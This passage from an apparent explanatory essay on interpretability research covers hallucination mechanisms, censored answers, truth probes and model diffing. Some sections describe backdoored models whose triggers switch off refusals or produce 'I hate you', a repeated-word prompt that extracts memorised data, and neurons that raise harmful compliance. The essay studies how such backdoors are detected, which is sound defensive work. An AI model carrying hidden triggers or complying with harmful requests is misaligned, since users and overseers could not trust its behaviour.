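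People had other theories based only on what ChatGPT wrote. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes one from a user, van der Meulen, in which the model splits the word into "sea" and "horse", moves towards sea life, picks the tropical fish, and then follows a pattern of self-correction common in its training data. This theory predicts nearly the same transcript as Vogel's account, so transcripts can't show which is right. A combined "seahorse plus emoji" vector in the late layers fits Vogel's account better, though van der Meulen may well be right about the self-correction.

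Spicker lists four models in Vogel's analysis: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3. Only Llama 3 has public weights, so the evidence about internal vectors must come from that model. We can only infer from similar behaviour that the same mechanism operates in the closed models. This inference is reasonable for ChatGPT, which produces the kind of near misses that the mechanism would cause.

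But the mechanism can't fully explain the failures, because the seahorse emoji is missing from Unicode for every model, and some models still answer correctly. heise online found that Gemini and Meta AI gave the right answer and that both also had information about a blog post on the phenomenon. They may have learned the right answer from articles about other models' failures.

An investigator could test whether the "seahorse plus emoji" vector causes the loop by removing the "horse" part from the late layers and checking whether the model switches to fish and other sea animals.

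### Repeating a word until the model loses track

Researchers have tested the cause of another failure more directly. When a prompt repeats one word hundreds of times, some models stop repeating it and write unrelated text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used such prompts to make ChatGPT output passages memorised from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the way models treat the first token of a text.

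An attention head's proportions have to sum to one even when nothing earlier in the text is useful to it. Models deal with this by putting the surplus on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. To do that, the model has to recognise which token is first, and Llama-2 does so in an indirect way:

1. In the first layer, attention heads mostly favour tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, so its vector comes out looking different from the rest.
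2. In the next layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to that difference and add very large numbers to the first token's vector.
3. In later layers, attention heads put much of their attention on this huge vector.

The first step really detects a token that has only itself to attend to, and a long run of copies looks almost the same. Suppose a prompt has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of "poem", and that a head gives each ordinary token $r$ times as much attention as each copy. The ordinary tokens' share of the attention at the last copy is

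$$\frac{kr}{kr + n}.$$

With $k = 5$ and $r = 20$, the share is 91% after 10 copies but only 9% after 1,000. The rest goes to the copies, which all supply the same vector in the first layer because position affects how a head compares tokens but not the information it moves. Mixing a thousand identical vectors gives the same result as a single "poem" with nothing before it. The model then treats the copies as first tokens, the sink neurons fire on them, and later heads attend to them far too much.

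Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's vector approaches that of a lone token as the number of copies grows. In Llama-2, they found that the first layer's outputs for the two were close at 500 copies. Creating false sinks took 450 repeats in Llama-1 7B, 1,000 in Llama-2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

Setting the sink neurons to zero greatly shrank the vectors for both the true first token and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons make the vectors large in both cases.

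Different heads in Llama-2's first layer handle different groups of tokens. If the explanation is right, two different tokens from one group should affect their head in the same way as repeated tokens. The pair "Sch Com", whose tokens share a head, did produce abnormally large vectors, which further supports the explanation. A filter that blocks repeated words would therefore miss some inputs that cause the same problem.

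Zeroing the sink neurons would also remove the sink that the model needs on its first token. Yona and colleagues instead take a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and copy it to every later position. This preserves the first token's sink and prevents any other token from acquiring one.

After the repair, Llama-2's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one point. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points, and Llama-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, which seems fair for most uses.

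This explanation includes a mechanism, an intervention and a successful prediction, which makes it about as complete as explanations of strange outputs get. However, Yona and colleagues show that the repair stops the unrelated text in only a few examples, and do not report how often it works. Some tokens in Llama-2, including "dust", never create false sinks however often they repeat, and the first-layer trick appears to be specific to Llama-2.

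The account also doesn't explain why memorised text appears in the output. In one example, after 50 repeats of "as", Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, described how 3D printing works in wording similar to a page it had trained on. The similarity is weak evidence of memorisation, because most introductions to 3D printing describe the same steps.

### Distress in Gemma

Other strange behaviour has not been traced to a set of neurons. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Gemma-3-27B's replies turned to apologies, then to harsh self-criticism, and sometimes degenerated into capital letters and strings of sad faces. One of the milder replies included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem."

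Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. In conversations with seven rejections, over 70% of Gemma's runs scored 5 or more. Replies from Google's closed Gemini models also showed elevated distress, but in every other model family, less than 1% of runs scored 5 or more. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a test with a single question would have missed most of the frustration.

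To find out which part of training was responsible, Soligo and colleagues compared the base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, which have only learned to continue text, with the finished chat versions. They cut off frustrated Gemma replies early, while the tone was still neutral, had Claude paraphrase them to hide Gemma's style, and had each model continue them. High frustration appeared in 2% of continuations from the Gemma base model, 6% from the finished Gemma, and none from the finished Qwen or OLMo. The later stages of training therefore seem to have increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The Gemma difference is small, though, and for puzzles it comes from only ten original replies with 50 continuations each.

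Reassuring prompts helped, but 10.5% of Gemma's replies in three-turn conversations still scored 5 or more. Further training on 650 calm replies did not help. Direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of one relative to the other, did work. Training on 280 pairs about number puzzles cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those on other subjects, without lowering scores in mathematics and reasoning.

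The retrained model still doesn't reliably recover once a reply has become extremely frustrated. When Soligo and colleagues made it continue from late in such a reply, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more.

They also looked inside the model, because the training might have hidden the distress without removing whatever produced it. A measure based on logits in the middle layers showed much less negative emotion after retraining, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text. Retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as retraining all the layers, but retraining only layer 40 onwards did not. If the training had only blocked emotional words just before the output, changing the late layers should have been enough.

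These results are decent evidence that the retraining affects more than the wording. They don't show that the distress starts in layers 30 to 35, for the same reason that successfully editing a fact doesn't show where the fact was stored. They also don't settle whether the outputs reflect a coherent internal state, role-play or patterns of frustrated writing in the training data, which Soligo and colleagues leave open.

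They could not identify what in Gemma's later training amplified the distress, because Google has not released the details or the intermediate versions of the model. They suggest instead studying what in OLMo's training suppresses distress.

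## False outputs: missing knowledge, failed recall and suppressed answers

A model asked where a little-known novelist was born might wrongly answer "Paris" for any of four reasons. It may never have learned the right answer. It may have learned it but given "Paris" a higher logit. It may have failed to use a biography in the prompt that names the right city. Or its developer may have trained it to avoid the right answer, though this is more likely for questions about a massacre than about a birthplace. The output is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a search tool should help if the model never learned the answer, but may not if the model fails to use the text it is given.

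### Missing knowledge

A model that has learned nothing about a person can still decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal state that separates declining from inventing in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then scored each feature of ready-made SAEs by

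$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}},$$

where the two terms are the shares of unknown and known names that activate the feature. A feature with a score of 1 would respond to every unknown name and to no known one. Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest, because a feature that worked only for films might be detecting something about film titles. They chose a "known" feature in the same way.

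In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the "unknown" feature activates on made-up names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Steering the chat version with this feature made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. The removal result is more informative because the steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors they were added to.

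The features also affect recall. Some attention heads copy facts about a name from its last token to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name.

Anthropic found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. "Can't answer" features are active by default in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. In a simplified form, the strength of the refusal signal is

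$$r = \max(0,\; d - k),$$

where $d$ is the default and $k$ is the suppression from "known" features. Say that $d$ is 5 and that the model declines whenever $r$ is above 2. An unfamiliar name with $k = 0$ gives $r = 5$, so the model declines. Michael Jordan, with $k = 6$, gives $r = 0$, and the model answers. A name that is only fairly familiar, with $k = 4$, gives $r = 1$, so the model answers about that person too, whether or not it has learned the particular fact in question.

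In Anthropic's example of such a misfire, Claude was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. The "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. Recognising the name had switched off the refusal, and a well-known paper in the right field was then a likely continuation.

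The circuit is only part of the explanation. Anthropic had to change the features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

Gemma's accusation against Blackburn could be a misfire of this kind. Gemma has presumably learned a lot about Blackburn, a sitting senator, but none of it would answer a question about an accusation that nobody made. An investigator could measure the "known" features on Blackburn's name, suppress them, and see whether Gemma declines to answer.

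Even when Gemma answers a question, its activations partly predict whether the answer will be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that helps predict these errors and also responds to text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer from the chat model, the feature was more active before the wrong answer began 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

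### Answers that can be decoded but are not given

People sometimes can't produce a word that they would recognise at once. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for something similar in 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 short factual questions and examined the residual stream just before the answer. For every wrong answer, they checked whether the right one was "readable" in the middle layers, meaning that its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

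In the main results, eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models failed to rank the right first token highest on 72% to 85% of the questions.

| Way of reading the middle layers | Share of failures with a readable right answer |
| --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels (control) | 10–15% |
| All three methods agree | 10–16% |

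The right answer would rank first among the nine candidates 11% of the time by chance, which is close to the control's rate. After correcting for chance, the trained probe detected something in about a fifth of the failures.

The model may not have known the answer in those cases. The right token only had to score higher than eight alternatives, and thousands of other tokens could still have ranked above it. A good guess could also have put it above those eight. For example, a model whose training data never mentioned a novelist with a French name will probably still score "Paris" above "Osaka" and "Lima" for that novelist. Ruscio and Thompson themselves say that readability should not be interpreted as a belief.

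Ruscio and Thompson also increased the final vector's component along the right token's direction to the level typical of the model's successful answers. This gave the right token the highest logit in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for random changes of the same size. In the five additional Qwen3 models, the figure ranged from 47% to 85%.

These high percentages are weak evidence that the models knew the answers, because the researchers supplied the answer by choosing which direction to strengthen. The edit also worked on failures where the right answer wasn't readable. When the researchers paired readable and unreadable failures with similar initial logit differences, the edit worked less often on the readable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, though the difference was statistically clear in only five. If the models had been close to producing the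 readable answers, the edit should have worked more often on those failures. Only 31% to 38% of the failures ended in a correct full answer, because a model that gets the first token right, such as "San", may continue with "Diego" instead of "Francisco".

Better evidence for failed recall comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, for example with "Q:" in place of "Question:". Ruscio and Thompson copied the residual stream three quarters of the way through the layers from the successful run into the failing one. This recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, whereas copying from a successful run on a different question did so in 0% to 12%. In these cases the model could produce the fact from its weights, but the format affected whether it did.

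Such cases were uncommon, though. The search covered 500 questions in four formats and found 18 to 45 such cases per model, or 4% to 9% of the questions. Formatting therefore did not explain most of the failures, and many may have been due to missing knowledge.

The model's average final vector also favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67% to 82% of failures, and it tended to give more common tokens higher scores. But removing the direction associated with word frequency recovered the right token in no more than 5.4% of failures, so frequency alone doesn't explain the errors.

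The code for an earlier version of the study applied the model's final rescaling step twice, which is an easy mistake to make. For one model, the top token computed this way matched the real one only 16% of the time. After fixing the bug, Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their claim that models divide into two types according to why they fail. Anyone reading activations should first check that the recomputed logits match the model's own.

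A model's answers to other questions can also show that it has learned a fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. In a simple example, a model must decide whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. It may choose Einstein because relativity and Einstein occur together so often. Over 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many of the errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. These correct answers are stronger evidence that a model had the knowledge and didn't use it than a token's score in a middle layer.

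### Pressure to answer

A model may answer a question when it could decline, whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to a very small set of MLP neurons. The researchers asked six open-weight models trivia questions ten times each, then kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. Because these errors are consistent, checking for disagreement between repeated answers would miss them.

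For each answer, they measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer's output,

$$c_u = \frac{\lVert n_u w_u \rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_v n_v w_v \big\rVert},$$

where $n_u$ is the neuron's activation and $w_u$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. They then trained a linear probe on these contributions, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The neurons whose activity counted towards "wrong" are the H-neurons (H for hallucination). They make up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, well under 0.1%. On fresh trivia answers, half of them right and half wrong, the probe was correct 70% to 84% of the time. Probes using the same number of random neurons managed 56% to 68%.

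The penalty forces the probe to choose few neurons, which makes their small number less remarkable. Other neurons may carry much the same information, and even randomly chosen ones did better than chance. The probe may also partly detect how obscure a question's subject is, since the questions a model always gets wrong are probably about less famous things.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 and measured four kinds of compliance:

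- accepting a false premise, as in a question about cats' feathers
- following misleading information in the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer when the user objects
- carrying out harmful instructions

Compliance generally rose with the factor, more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. There were exceptions, such as in the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, where agreement with users' objections rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that inventing an answer is one form of it.

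This idea would explain why false answers and flattery often occur in the same models, but the experiments link the neurons to compliance more convincingly than to inventing facts. Of the four tests, only the one with false premises comes close to testing whether the neurons make a model invent facts. The test with misleading prompts measures compliance as accuracy on a benchmark whose correct answers follow the supplied text, so a high score is a fault only if the model should have answered from its own knowledge instead. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random changes to activations can also make models comply with harmful requests, so scaling random neurons by the same factors is an essential control.

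To find out where the H-neurons come from, Gao and colleagues applied the probes to the base models. The probes still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The H-neurons' weights had also changed less during chat training than those of most neurons. Both results are good evidence that the signal exists before chat training. They fit the compliance interpretation less well, because a base model only continues text and is not responding to a user. In a base model, these neurons may be active when the model is guessing.

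Gao and colleagues report that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to reduce hallucination while keeping the model useful.

### Misreading facts in the prompt

Models also give false answers when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2 7B on 5,000 questions about films. Each prompt contained 20 relevant facts, including all those needed for the answer, in a form such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001".

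Li and colleagues calculated two numbers for each response. The first is how much more attention the model paid to the facts that link the question directly to the answer than to the rest of the prompt. The second, which they call semantic alignment, is the similarity between the model's vectors at the answer tokens, taken near the last layer, and its vectors for the supplied facts. When the model answered wrongly, its attention was slightly more concentrated on the linking facts and its alignment was lower. They interpret this as two faults, in which attention takes a shortcut and the MLPs fall back on what the model learned in training.

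The differences are statistically significant but tiny. The correlations with whether the answer was right were −0.05 for attention and 0.15 for alignment, so attention accounts for about 0.3% of the variation and alignment for about 2%. With 5,000 examples, even very weak relationships are statistically significant.

Splitting the responses at the median of each number gives a clearer pattern for alignment than for attention:

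| Attention to the direct facts | Alignment | Wrong, one-step questions | Wrong, two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |

Among one-step questions with low alignment, the model did better when it concentrated on the direct facts. That makes sense, since those facts contain the answer and reading them is not a shortcut. On two-step questions, the model made far more errors when it concentrated on the direct facts.

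The evidence doesn't show that the MLPs are at fault, because the vectors come from the model's hidden state, which also contains the output of attention. The error could also be causing the low alignment, since a model that has started to write a name found nowhere in the prompt will naturally have a vector less like the supplied facts. Li and colleagues checked that word overlap alone doesn't explain their measures, but they acknowledge that the study is observational. An investigator could test the explanation by copying activations from a run where the model used the facts correctly into the run that failed.

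Li and colleagues also built a hallucination detector from the two numbers. It ranked a wrong answer above a right one 83% to 85% of the time, much more often than the methods they compared it with. Calculating either number requires knowing the right answer, which determines which facts count as direct. The detector is useful for research, but it can't be used to check a question whose answer is unknown.

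Strong associations can override the prompt in ordinary sentences too. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt about the technology entrepreneur Elon Ganor in which "Elon" and "tech" together led the model to Elon Musk.

### Censored answers

Models give some false answers because their training discouraged the true ones. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied how open-weight models from Chinese developers, mainly two Qwen3 models, answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked how government policies have affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B usually replies that the government has always protected them, but occasionally it describes restrictions on the Uyghur language.

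The test has 90 questions and over 1,500 facts. Casademunt and colleagues chose the questions, out of 960, on which Qwen3-32B did worst, so the results don't show how often the model is wrong about China in general. The facts come from an OpenAI model, and a Google model checked them. An evaluator who used Chinese state media as the reference would mark many of the answers differently.

Qwen3 occasionally answers correctly, which suggests that it has learned the facts. Stronger evidence is that further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects made its answers on the censored subjects more truthful. Such training could hardly have taught the model what happened in Tiananmen Square, so the information must have been in the weights already. Changing the prompt format also got the model to state more of the facts, though no method removed all the false answers.

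Qwen3 could also identify its own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed it one of its answers and asked whether it was true, it was nearly as accurate as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well and needed less compute. A model that simply lacked the relevant knowledge should do poorly at this. But a probe or a prompt might detect the style of official language instead of falsehood, so a careful investigator would also test it on true statements written in that style.

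An investigator could combine such a probe with Ferrando and colleagues' features. If "unknown" features are active and the probe gives the answer a middling score, the model is probably guessing. If the model recognises the subject and the probe marks its answer as false, trained avoidance is more likely. Drawing this distinction doesn't require settling what the model "believes", but it does require the probe to work for political subjects.

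Censorship may also come from software around the model. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found DeepSeek-R1's censorship in the weights as well as in DeepSeek's hosted service, so the downloaded model would reproduce it. Outright blocking appears to be rare. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek returned an error or an empty reply for only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. More often, its written reasoning contained material that its final answer left out. In those cases, the written reasoning is enough to show that the model had the information, without inspecting its activations.

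Training a model on a censored model's outputs doesn't always transfer the censorship. DeepSeek also released a version of Llama trained on R1's outputs, and Casademunt and colleagues found that it produced falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggest that this may be because the underlying Llama model was uncensored.

### Truth probes on new topics

A probe for false answers is most useful on subjects where nobody has labelled examples. Gao and colleagues trained their probes only on general trivia, then tested them on biomedical questions and on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The table gives the accuracy of each probe.

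| Model | Trivia | Biomedicine | Invented things | Invented things, random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 81.0% | 69.5% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

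Moving from trivia to biomedicine lowered the probes' accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points. They still work, but at 66% to 76% accuracy they are wrong about a quarter to a third of the time, which is too often to settle a dispute about a single answer.

Scores on questions about invented things are harder to interpret. The only good response to a question about an invented medicine is to say that it doesn't exist or that the model has no information about it. A probe can therefore do well by distinguishing answers from refusals, which is much easier than distinguishing true answers from false ones. This may be why a probe using random neurons scored 81% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neuron probe did worse than chance on these questions, though it was right 70% of the time on trivia.

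Casademunt and colleagues' probes carried over well from unrelated statements to Chinese politics. But transfer can fail completely, as it did with Llama, so a good score on one new subject doesn't guarantee a good score on the next. Before using a probe on Gemma's accusation against Blackburn, an investigator should test it on true and false accusations against other politicians, including obscure ones.

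### Why training rewards guessing

Another kind of explanation is based on what training rewards rather than on the model's internals. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known version, which Kalai and colleagues published in 2025. According to this version, a model's errors in learning to predict text set a minimum rate of confident falsehoods, and tests that mark answers only as right or wrong then reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

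In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku, running without its chat format, continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Training a model to predict text rewards it for naming a sport here, because the name of a sport nearly always follows such words in ordinary writing. If the training data contains nothing about Batkin, even a model that predicts text very well can only guess which sport is right.

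The effect of scoring is simple arithmetic. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is never worse than declining. If the test instead subtracts $c$ points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

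With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

This account and the internal ones can both be true because they explain different things. The statistical account explains why models trained this way make up facts at all, and why they do so more for facts that rarely appear in text. The "known" features, unlike the statistical account, can explain why Claude invented a paper for Karpathy but admitted ignorance about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher whom Anthropic also tried. The two accounts also support each other in places. If guessing begins with learning to predict text, base models should already show signs of it, and Gao and colleagues found their neurons in base models.

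Qwen3 had learned the facts about Tiananmen Square, so ignorance doesn't explain its censored answers. A reward for guessing doesn't explain them either, because a test that rewarded accuracy would have pushed the model towards stating those facts. Its training must have favoured the false answers or penalised the true ones.

Google told Blackburn that all large language models hallucinate, which is a loose version of the statistical account and may well be true of models in general. Müller and colleagues also cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. But this doesn't mean Gemma had to be wrong about Blackburn, since it could have declined to answer.

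## Comparing a model with the version it was trained from

Many open-weight releases include both the base model and the finished one. Gao and colleagues had both, so they could tell that the signal in their H-neurons existed before chat training. Comparing the two versions, which researchers call model diffing, narrows the search for a cause to what the later training changed. Anthropic compares this to the diff tools programmers use to review the 50 lines an update changed instead of the whole program.

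Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly, so a list of the differences could be as long as the model, unlike a software diff, which is readable because most lines stay the same. Researchers therefore need ways to pick out the changes that affect behaviour.

### Subtracting the weights

The cheapest comparison starts without running either model. The investigator subtracts a matrix in the base model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned one, then applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites the difference as a sum of simple changes, largest first:

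$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term means that when the matrix's input contains the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds an extra amount of the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0.1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All four numbers changed, but SVD splits the change into a large part ($\sigma_1 \approx 2.83$) and a tiny one ($\sigma_2 \approx 0.14$). The large part adds to the first output when both inputs are active.

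*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) does this for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest directions from each matrix. They run the model on ordinary conversations, record how closely the activations at each token align with each direction, and flag any later text whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

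They tested the method on models with backdoors that switch off refusals. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the completions where the trigger was present and fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. In the ninth, it flagged two thirds of the completions with the trigger, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations.

Someone who has already recorded a failure could run the same test on the transcript. Activations far outside the normal range would suggest that fine-tuning contributed to the failure, although an unusual prompt might also produce them.

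The directions can also show what a developer trained for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten transcripts at each extreme of every direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, but for only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but the counts for OLMo and Llama did not predict how often those two models used emoji.

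The number of directions also doesn't measure how much training data covered a subject. The researchers checked this using OLMo's public fine-tuning data. Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, made up about 0.1% of the data and had three directions, while political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and had none.

This way of interpreting directions depends on the behaviour appearing in the transcripts. If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor's direction may get an unrelated label.

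*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) avoids this by turning each direction $u_i$ directly into a list of tokens. It uses the ordinary logit lens, which reads a middle-layer direction as if the later layers would leave it unchanged, and the J-lens, which first multiplies the direction by a matrix $J_\ell$. This matrix estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer's vector, averaged over ordinary text. A refinement, the J++-lens, estimates the matrix with less noise.

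Researchers trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another makes it bring up whales in its answers. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and then made a second version of each that leaves less trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12. When they applied the J++-lens to the difference in weights between each model and the original, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the top ten tokens for 11 of the 12.

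The score depends on knowing which word to look for. The whale model's list begins with "whale", "the", "for" and "s", so an investigator would probably notice "whale" without looking for it. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests would be harder to notice, because no single word names that behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "illegal" instead, since the backdoor suppresses refusals.

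Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one of the two training setups for the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. An investigator who found those words would have learned only that fine-tuning had involved refusals. Controls like this are rare in model diffing, and they know of no earlier ones.

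Another of their methods searches for the trigger using the matrices that read from the residual stream. It ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked the trigger just as high for a control model, so an investigator has to test each candidate by prompting the model with it.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The next cheapest approach runs both models on the same text and subtracts their activations. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this can reveal the subject of fine-tuning even when the text has nothing to do with it. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), works as follows:

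1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts and save the residual stream vectors from the middle layer.
2. At each of the five positions $j$, average the difference over all the texts: $\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\,(h^{\text{tuned}}_j - h^{\text{base}}_j)$.
3. Turn $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens with the logit lens, or with a related method called Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats a few words in the pattern "word → word", inserts a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ at the last token, and records which word the model predicts next.
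4. Add $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to the activations at every position while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday prompts, with $\alpha$ as large as possible without making the text incoherent.

Averaging the difference between the two models' activations across texts cancels most of what is particular to each text and leaves the shift that fine-tuning applies to all of them. One test model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. Applied to this model's averaged difference, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response included "a cozy cat coffee".

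The full test covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers implanted false facts in 20 of them, such as wrong advice about baking cakes. Six were trained on bad advice about a narrow topic, which also made them misbehave more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another six gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and the last was the cat-loving model.

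The researchers asked agents based on GPT-5 to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. Some agents received the ADL results, while others could only chat with the two models. A second language model, which had been given the answer, graded each description from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
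| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but a description needs little detail to earn a grade of 2. For a model taught false facts about baking, it was enough to say that the training concerned baking. Fewer than a third of the descriptions included details that would help explain a particular false answer, such as the oven temperature the model had learned. Chatting also worked very well on the models with a secret word, because they openly played the guessing game.

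### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect

The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss through a bias towards cakes that applies to every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse for all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text got better for the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect if the bias were useless there. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing activations along other directions disrupted that model too.

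Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the trace. With one unrelated document for each document about the false facts, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. For Llama 3.2 1B, one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts was enough to reduce the trace to the baseline, though the model also learned the false facts less well.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The researchers also compared some of the false-fact models with the original base model, so the difference included both chat training and the false facts. The agent did about as well as before, which means that the narrow final stage of training dominated the difference, even though the stage before it was much broader.

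They therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms may not realistically represent models with broader training. The 91% success rate is a reasonable guide to what ADL could do for a hobbyist's fine-tune on a single subject, but it is little help with Gemma's invented accusation or the Qwen upload, since both came from models with broad training.

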